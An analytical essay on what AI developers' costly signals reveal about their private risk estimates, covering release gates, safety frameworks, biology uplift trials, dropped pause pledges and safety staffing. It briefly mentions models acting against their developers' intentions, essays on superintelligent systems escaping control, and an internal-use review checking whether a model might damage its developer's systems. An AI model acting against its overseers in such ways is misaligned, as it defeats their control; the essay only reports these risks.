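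| Tied hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |

Quek tested how people respond to each kind of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. With tied hands and installment costs, too, threats at a cost of 2 were no more credible than costless ones. Only reducible costs improved credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. These judgments about imaginary countries show what persuades an audience, which may not be what separates an honest sender from a bluffer.

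Spending on a precaution helps us infer a company's risk estimate only if a worried company can bear the expense more easily than a calm one. Spending on interpretable models may qualify, because a worried company expects to recover some of the money by avoiding accidents. But a calm company may recover it too if interpretable models are easier to sell.

A promise to pause can even be a sign that a developer sees little risk. Suppose a developer pledges to stop if its tests reveal a dangerous ability. It can make this pledge more easily if it thinks such a result is very unlikely than if it expects the result next year, followed by an expensive interruption. A developer that later weakens its pledge may have stopped caring about the danger, or it may have come to think that it will soon reach the limit it set.

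CSET also studied how companies signal their intentions when they release language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET classed this as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue. Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI because of the decision, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Using that whole loss as C could greatly overstate it, because Anthropic made the decision before anyone had seen how popular ChatGPT would become and may have expected to lose far less.

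Signals also become less informative as they age. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify a "type shift" problem, which is that the standard theory assumes the sender's aims stay the same, but leaders leave and people change their minds. They also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today becomes trivial compared with what the sender could gain later. Both problems apply to companies. A startup's pledge is evidence of what its founders believed at the time, and a penalty that would have ruined the startup may hardly matter once the company is worth a trillion dollars.

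Few signals in AI are both believable and practical. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Brundage says this is partly because the same general-purpose system can be used harmlessly or harmfully. The evidence that would reassure outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage wrote before the 2024 US election that no testing before release had come close to proving a developer benign, which by his definition includes showing that its statements about risk are complete and accurate.

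Brundage also expects the shortage to make companies behave worse. A developer that can't tell whether its rivals are being careful has more reason to cut corners, because it fears losing to a less careful one. An outsider could then mistake the developer's distrust of its competitors for confidence that its technology is safe.

### What competition does to safety choices

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online for a race in which the researchers controlled the risk. They analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The two players in a pair acted as companies developing a technology, and in every round each chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and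 then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payments from individual rounds.

A winner could later suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and both failed. They expected people facing a 90% maximum to play Safe more often than people facing a 60% maximum, but the two groups behaved almost identically, each choosing Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on. They also expected people who took bigger gambles in a separate task to play Unsafe more often, but found no such link. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

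These results suggest that beliefs are hard to infer from conduct. The players knew their maximum risk exactly, yet an observer who saw only their choices could not have told the 60% group from the 90% group.

The opponent's behavior was a better predictor. For a participant who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 80% to 90% higher after the opponent played Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, being one step further behind lowered the odds of playing Safe again by about 26%, which would take a player from a 50% chance to about 43%. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappeared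 or reversed.

All the findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after seeing their predictions fail. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the figures describe associations, not causes. The setback in their game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many other people.

Competition can also push safety spending up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training and bargains with each business over fees. The businesses then add their own safety training and compete for customers. They bear the cost of accidents such as toxic replies or bad legal advice.

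In this model, businesses generally aim for more safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals, and taking those sales benefits the business but not the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, the businesses' safety target is about 53% above the level that is best for the industry when five businesses sell moderately similar products and the parameter for how quickly training reduces accidents is 1.

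The supplier may spend too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the benefit its safety work creates. More competition among the businesses can also reduce their profits and the reward for investing in safety, so the effect of competition on total safety is mixed. The model has only one supplier and therefore no race between developers. It excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

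The experiment and the model describe different kinds of competition. Rivalry may encourage risk-taking when the fastest company wins, while companies that lose money over accidents have a commercial reason to prevent them. In either case, a company can change its safety spending without changing its beliefs about risk. Spending to prevent embarrassing chatbot errors is therefore weak evidence that a company fears mass-casualty events. Spending on dangers that customers never ask about is harder to explain commercially.

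### Does continued building prove disbelief?

Continuing to build AI doesn't show that executives disbelieve their own warnings, because they may think stopping would not remove the danger. Suppose an executive puts the chance of extinction at 20% if the company keeps building and 19% if it stops, because competitors would build the same systems anyway (both figures are invented). Stopping would cut the risk by only one percentage point. For the shareholders of the $900 billion company in the earlier example, that reduction is worth $9 billion, far less than the $500 billion cost of stopping.

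*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical engineer at OpenAI who thinks that everyone will probably die from superintelligent AI, but that resigning would barely change the odds. In the meantime, staying brings a large salary and the company of important people. Someone who reasons this way could be very frightened and still keep working there.

However, one percentage point is small only compared with 20. Across eight billion people, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An executive who cares about those deaths can't justify continuing just because the company's contribution is minor. They must also expect AI's benefits to outweigh the deaths, or expect a more reckless company to take the lead if theirs stops. Continued building is therefore some evidence of what executives think stopping would achieve, or of how much they value other people's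 lives, but little evidence of the total risk they expect.

The 19% may also be too high. In the race experiment, people were more likely to play Safe after their opponent had done so. If real developers respond to each other in the same way, a company that slowed down would reduce the danger from its rivals as well as from itself. Executives have an interest in believing instead that others would build the technology anyway, because that belief lets them keep their jobs without feeling that they have abandoned their principles.

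An executive who sincerely held the 20% and 19% estimates would have a strong reason to want everyone to stop together, since a joint halt could remove most of the risk. In March 2023, Musk and other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, objects that none of them then paused. But an executive who held those estimates would have little reason to stop alone, so signing the call without pausing is as consistent with sincerity as with cynicism.

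A company's response to rules that would also bind its rivals is a better test, because the company can't use the excuse that others would carry on. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, an earlier safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition is some evidence that they were not just waiting for a rule that covered everyone, but it is limited because a company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, and a state law would not have bound every competitor abroad.

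### Is the talk of risk marketing?

Kayser-Bril, of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was repeating the wording of an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and praising voluntary rules for the industry.

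This shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but not that executives invented them for that purpose. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document or witness to support this claim, and his comparison with nuclear power counts against it. He notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, presumably because frightening the public was bad for business. If warning of disaster were an easy way to sell a dangerous product, we would expect other industries to have tried it.

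Anthropic's conduct in 2026 has given cynics another argument. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes them as asking why, if Mythos is so dangerous, Anthropic released another model, Fable, and fought a government that was imposing the kind of control the company claimed to want. Stratechery itself finds the company's actions understandable. A developer can consistently think one model is too dangerous for the public and another is safe enough, or want regulation while objecting to a sudden order aimed at itself.

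Obsolete tested the marketing theory by collecting statements by the heads of the largest technology companies. If fear of extinction helped the industry, these leaders should have been spreading it. In late 2024, Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, had compared AI to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young companies that needed attention and had no established business to protect.

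The timing of the warnings helps more with those two. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. Amodei also published a much more optimistic essay in October 2024. Obsolete attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If that is right, the public statements understate the private worry. But a company that had used fear to attract its first investors and engineers could also have dropped the subject once it no longer needed their attention.

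Amodei's warnings later became louder again. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes a 20,000-word essay he published in 2026 on the catastrophes that advanced AI might bring, including superintelligent systems escaping control and terrorists making biological weapons. This history doesn't fit well with either a steady loss of interest in the danger or a steady retreat under commercial pressure.

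*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the motives of chief executives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. But those motives do matter when inferring beliefs from the warnings. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound less worried in private than in public, which outsiders can sometimes check. The available accounts mostly suggest the reverse. An employee at one of the leading developers told Obsolete, after private conversations with "basically everyone relevant", that the concern was usually genuine. Coxon also claims that executives express fear privately. Both are secondhand reports from industry insiders, one of them anonymous, and are much weaker evidence than a record of what the executives wrote to each other at the time would be.

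## Reading release decisions and safety thresholds

Developers publish the rules for their release gates and many of the decisions they reach under them, so outsiders can study these gates more closely than most other internal controls. But a gate only allows or blocks a release, so its outcome can't show exactly where between 0 and 100% a developer's private risk estimate lies.

### How frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities

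Safety frameworks require extra safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of them define capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automating AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model rated High would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must add safeguards while it is still developing the model. Both ratings concern "severe harm", which the framework defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

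Having a framework reveals little about a company's risk estimate. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in 2024 that people can support an if-then rule without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who expects dangerous models next year thinks the rule will soon require expensive safeguards, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects it to require only a few tests. A company that isn't worried can therefore adopt the same framework as one that is. Outsiders learn more when a model approaches a threshold and the company has to decide what to do.

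### The "cannot rule out" rule

Developers can't directly test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, because that would mean making one. They mostly use easier tests instead, such as questions about virology. A model that fails these tests is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but one that passes might still be useless in a laboratory, so the tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous.

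Anthropic explained in 2025 that its original rule required it to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. (The 5% is invented, since Anthropic has never published such a number.)

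| Developer's estimate | Gate | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Open | The estimate is 5% or less |
| 6% | Closed | The estimate is above 5% |
| 95% | Closed | The estimate is above 5% |

Releasing a model reveals much more about a developer's risk estimate than withholding it does. Suppose a developer releases a model if it estimates the risk at below 5% and withholds it otherwise. If an outsider initially considers every estimate from 0 to 100% equally likely, their average guess is 50%. A release lowers that average to 2.5%, while a decision to withhold raises it only to 52.5%.

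A company that weighs costs and benefits would set its threshold at the break-even probability. If the safeguards cost $50 million and would save the company $1 billion when the model has the capability, it should add them if it puts the probability of the capability above 5%. If they cost only $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A decision to add cheap safeguards is therefore weaker evidence that the company thinks the capability is likely.

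The threshold also applies to the model's capability rather than to the likelihood of an attack. A developer might think there is a 50% chance that a model can guide a novice and, if it can, a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses it to carry out an attack. That developer would block the release while putting the chance of an attack that year at 0.05%.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

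In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's rule required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was "not sure if we can rule out the risk" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

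One of Anthropic's tests gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of Anthropic's results, the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The ratio between the two scores, 2.53, was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 but close enough to be worrying. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. Across those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. With results this imprecise, a company could fail to rule out the danger without thinking it likely.

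Anthropic chose the safeguards before it had the evidence. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to use them on its next top model whether or not the tests required it. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to start improving them. The decision is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expected from future models than of what it believed about Opus 4.

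The safeguards included filters that read users' messages and the model's replies, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic published no total cost, but it called the extra computing "moderate", and Anthropic (2026) later described the cost of the whole program to the company as "reasonable". Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests cleared the model. A developer could justify an inexpensive, reversible precaution even if it believed the risk was small, so adopting these safeguards implies only a low minimum for how much risk Anthropic believed there was.

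Neither imitation nor California's law can explain the decision, because Anthropic acted first and the law came four months later. Publicity might explain it, as might the embarrassment of ignoring a rule Anthropic had announced in 2023. But if Anthropic had mainly wanted attention, it could also have applied the safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it launched at the same time. The group using Sonnet 4 scored only 1.70 times as high as the internet group, and Anthropic left the model under the older protections. This suggests that the test results affected which models got the new safeguards.

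We can still infer that Anthropic did not consider the danger negligible and expected it to grow, but there is no sign that it considered an attack likely. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) placed AI-assisted biological attacks "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios", and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

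### ChatGPT agent and the High rating

Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI gave its first High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The rating is meant for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, and called the rating precautionary.

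The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored below the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. But it answered four out of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, whereas OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Biologists who tested it thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set someone with some experience back by months.

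OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if no single one looked important. An outsider can learn more from this argument than from the rating alone. If o3 was just below the threshold and ChatGPT agent was only slightly more capable, OpenAI's estimate for the agent was probably just above it. With the invented 5% threshold, the estimate might have risen from 4% to 6%, but we still don't know where OpenAI's real threshold lies.

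The safeguards could wrongly block requests from ordinary users. OpenAI ran every conversation through a filter that detected biology-related content, then sent what it flagged to a second, more thorough filter. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 35% of what the second filter flagged was acceptable. The share in everyday use could be quite different, but OpenAI said it had accepted some wrongly blocked requests in order to catch more dangerous ones. It planned to give vetted scientists a less restricted version, which would reduce the problem.

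The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic. In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that warning alongside the precautions Anthropic had announced a month earlier. OpenAI would have found it awkward to release a similar model without similar safeguards. But OpenAI said the work had taken more than a year, so it probably started before Anthropic's announcement.

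If OpenAI wanted the rating mainly for publicity, we would expect it to neglect the safeguards that outsiders can't see, such as the strong security its framework also requires for High models. *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis posted the week after the launch, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it met that standard, and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had. But OpenAI rated the same model below High for cyberattacks, so it was not exaggerating every danger.

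In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating for almost the same stated reason. This second rating adds little evidence about what OpenAI privately believes, because the company would have struggled to justify weaker protections for a more capable model.

### A laboratory check on the 2025 gates

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the models of mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus) stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models included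 Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5, all without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

| Share of participants succeeding | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture alone, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

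Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance. But people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, included both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

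This result doesn't show that the developers were insincere in 2025. The specialists and forecasters also expected AI to more than double the success rate, and a developer could have honestly shared that expectation and been wrong. These outside forecasts also suggest that the developers didn't need secret evidence to close their gates.

The trial also does not show that the gates should have been open, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a developer had thought there was a 20% chance that its models doubled those odds and an 80% chance that they made no difference. The result of four successes against five is about 2.4 times as likely if the models make no difference, so the developer should lower its 20% to just under 10%, which would still keep the gate closed under the invented 5% rule.

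The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. A more skilled user might have got better answers from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly since newer models have appeared.

Anthropic helped fund the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The trial might have shown that Anthropic's safeguards were unnecessary, so funding it is mild evidence that the company wanted to know whether they were needed. In February 2026, Anthropic called the evidence from such studies ambiguous and complained that stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

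### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made that complaint when it announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The original policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises public but non-binding safety goals and regular reports on overall risk.

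Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic may also have dropped the pledge because it expected to have to honor it soon. Suppose a pause would cost $50 billion and the pledge is worth $2 billion in reputation. The company gains from keeping the pledge in place as long as it thinks the chance of having to pause is below 4%. If its estimate rises from 1% to 10%, it does better by withdrawing the pledge, even though it now thinks dangerous models are more likely.

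Two facts fit this explanation. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". And on the day the new policy took effect, it gave staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had already shown signs during training that it would be unusually capable. The people revising the policy probably knew that a much stronger model was coming. But this doesn't prove that the model prompted the change, since intense competition would have given Anthropic more to lose from a pause at any level of risk.

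The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word by dropping the pledge. Anthropic's willingness to accept that criticism suggests that it thought the pledge was constraining it or soon would. The decision is evidence that executives saw little benefit in stopping alone, but it is weaker evidence about whether they expected disaster.

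Anthropic also lists three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026, so an outsider comparing two of its release decisions first has to check that the threshold was the same for both.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defensive work by selected partners. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

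The decision is more informative than the ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic wasn't carrying out an earlier promise and gave up general sales of its most capable model. It published no estimate of the lost revenue, so we can't calculate a floor, but the decision probably cost much more than running filters.

The restriction concerned cyberattacks, however, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks covered by its policy to be low. It called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions very low but higher than for earlier models. Reading the restriction as a sign that Anthropic feared imminent catastrophe from this model would contradict the company's assessment. That assessment could understate Anthropic's private view, but the restriction is not evidence that it does.

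Publicity and a shortage of computing capacity remain possible explanations for the restriction, though Anthropic's later actions are some evidence against a shortage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed its Fable models to make Mythos-level capabilities more widely available, because Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. If Fable needs about as much computing power as Mythos, a shortage would have limited both. Fable's wider release therefore suggests that the restriction depended on safeguards, at least by then. Publicity is harder to rule out, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is.

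### Mythos 5.2 stays below the higher threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos Preview had probably already crossed the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons.

This is an open gate, so it should put an upper limit on Anthropic's estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The limit depends on who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic still had to show that a model was well below the threshold, the limit might be as low as 5%. But since February 2026 its policy has focused less on ruling capabilities out and more on an overall judgment of which thresholds a model has crossed. If a company declares a threshold crossed only when it thinks this is more likely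 than not, it could leave the gate open at an estimate of 45%.

Commercial pressure also gives a company a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favor of leaving a gate open, since closing it means paying for safeguards or delaying a product. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgment, because its models were getting top scores on many of the more objective tests. It also said then that its conclusion about new kinds of weapons was substantially uncertain.

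Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. An outsider can reasonably infer that Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had clearly crossed the threshold. The judgment is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's estimate for its next model. Anthropic also continued to restrict access to Mythos 5.2, so the judgment does not mean that the company considered the model harmless.

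### When the government closes the gate

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone and called the order a misunderstanding (Fortune, 2026).

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and get help finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the government's order as arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 once the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government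 standoff*).

The withdrawal is almost no evidence of what Anthropic believed. Anthropic's objections and Fable's quick return suggest that the company considered the model safe enough to sell, but any company would have had a financial reason to object after losing its newest products.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an even clearer example. In late June, OpenAI released it to a small group of trusted partners, much as Mythos Preview had been released in April. But the White House had asked for the limit on GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which described the request as the first of its kind before a launch. The two access lists alone therefore don't show that both developers were worried about their models. OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request and argued that such a process should not become the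 long-term default. After further government testing, the company scheduled a public launch for July 9, Axios reported.

These interventions also make later decisions harder to interpret. A developer that now restricts a model voluntarily may be trying to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. In April 2026, no government had yet issued such an order to an American developer, so fear of one explains the limits on Mythos Preview less well than it would explain a similar decision today.

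### Gates on internal use

Before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview in February, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed this review, which was the first of its kind that Anthropic had held before internal use.

A review gate like this is harder to explain as publicity than a restricted release, because customers don't notice a one-day delay inside a company and no product launch depends on it. But Anthropic did describe the review in its public report in April, so it may have hoped for some credit.

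The potential loss is also easier to interpret. If a model deletes research data or leaks the company's software, the developer bears much of the damage, whereas most victims of a biological attack would be outsiders. Suppose the delay cost Anthropic $20 million in lost work, a serious internal accident would cost it $10 billion, and the review would prevent half of these accidents. Anthropic must then have put the chance of an accident at 0.4% or more. All three figures are invented, but an outsider could estimate the real ones more easily than the company's losses from a pandemic.

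Anthropic said it introduced the review because it was concerned about how capable the model appeared to be. Ordinary engineering caution could also explain the review, since companies routinely test new software before connecting it to important systems. So could the law, because California now requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. But neither explains very well why Anthropic introduced the review for this model.

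The review was also short. If Anthropic had thought a serious accident was likely, we would expect it to have waited longer than a day, unless it believed more time would reveal little. In its April report, Anthropic acknowledges that staff found some problems with its safety processes only after starting to use the model.

Internal gates that a developer has written down but not put into practice are weaker evidence, because the developer can promise them as easily as it can promise a pause. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development and nine include conditions for halting a release.

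## Reading hiring, staffing and safety budgets

A company can write a safety check into a policy for almost nothing, but it has to pay people to carry the check out. Vacancies, team sizes and budgets reflect what management decided to pay for. Employees may think quite differently, and resignations and open letters reflect their views.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
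| Vacancy | Which harm the company is preparing for, and since when | Date first advertised, duties, pay, and whether anyone took the job |
| Team size | How much safety work management wants done | Full-time staff whose main job is safety, counting each person once |
| Budget share | What management gives up for safety when money or chips are short | Safety spending or computing divided by the company's total for the same period |
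| Resignation | How strongly one employee objects | What the person gave up, the reasons given, and how often people leave similar teams |

### What a job advertisement shows

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run the framework behind its High and Critical ratings. The duties included testing models for dangerous capabilities, working out how those capabilities could cause severe harm, and overseeing safeguards. The salary was $555,000 a year plus shares, and Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful.

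The $555,000 salary implies very little about OpenAI's risk estimate. For a company that would lose $20 billion in an accident, that salary is worth paying if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 0.003 percentage points. If the shares made the post ten times as expensive, the required reduction would still be only 0.03 points. Few people have experience of this work and several developers want to hire them, so the salary may mostly reflect competition for staff. The post was not new either, since OpenAI had set up its preparedness team in 2023. The vacancy therefore shows that management still wanted the work done, but it doesn't show that management had become more worried.

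Job advertisements are better evidence of which harm a company has in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recruited specialists in biological and chemical weapons, whom they wouldn't need to prevent rude or inaccurate chatbot replies. But a company might hire such specialists because it fears an attack, because a law requires it to assess the danger, or because it wants government work.

Suppose a developer hires a chemist who used to inspect weapons sites. If the developer fears an attack, the chemist will probably design tests and have some power to delay a launch. If it is mainly complying with California's law, it will probably have started recruiting around September 2025, when the governor signed the law, and the chemist will write the required risk summaries. If it wants a defense contract, the job advertisement will probably ask for a security clearance, and the chemist may work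 alongside the sales staff. Keeping the chemist after losing the contract would be evidence against the contract being the motive.

Security hiring is harder to interpret. A developer may hire security specialists to stop a hostile government from stealing a dangerous model, but it would want to protect even a harmless model, because theft would be a direct loss to the company.

Counting advertisements can also mislead. One advertisement may cover ten hires, and a company may post the same unfilled job three times. Vacancies may also fall because AI now does some of the work, rather than because management has lost interest. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's workforce, junior posts fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers said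 they had hired fewer people because of AI. If Anthropic advertised fewer junior safety posts over that period, AI could be the whole reason.

### Headcount and the denominator error

Suppose a developer's safety team grows from 50 people to 100 while the company grows from 500 to 2,000. The company could say it had doubled its safety staff, and a critic could reply that their share of the workforce had halved; both would be right. If most of the new employees work in sales and customer support, much of the fall in share comes from growth in those departments.

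| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 50 | 100 |
| All staff | 500 | 2,000 |
| Safety share of all staff | 10% | 5% |
| Technical staff | 400 | 800 |
| Safety share of technical staff | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The safety effort has doubled, halved or stayed the same, depending on the measure. The right measure depends on the question. Testing whether a new model can help with weapons takes about as much work at a company of 2,000 as at a company of 500, so the number of safety staff is a reasonable guide to whether the tests are adequate. Safety's share of technical staff is a better guide to management's priorities, because an engineer hired for safety could usually have worked on making models more capable instead. Its share of all staff is the least informative, since it falls whenever the company hires more salespeople.

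This error matters most at fast-growing companies. Anthropic tripled in size in about a year, so a safety team that only doubled in that time would have shrunk by a third as a share of the company.

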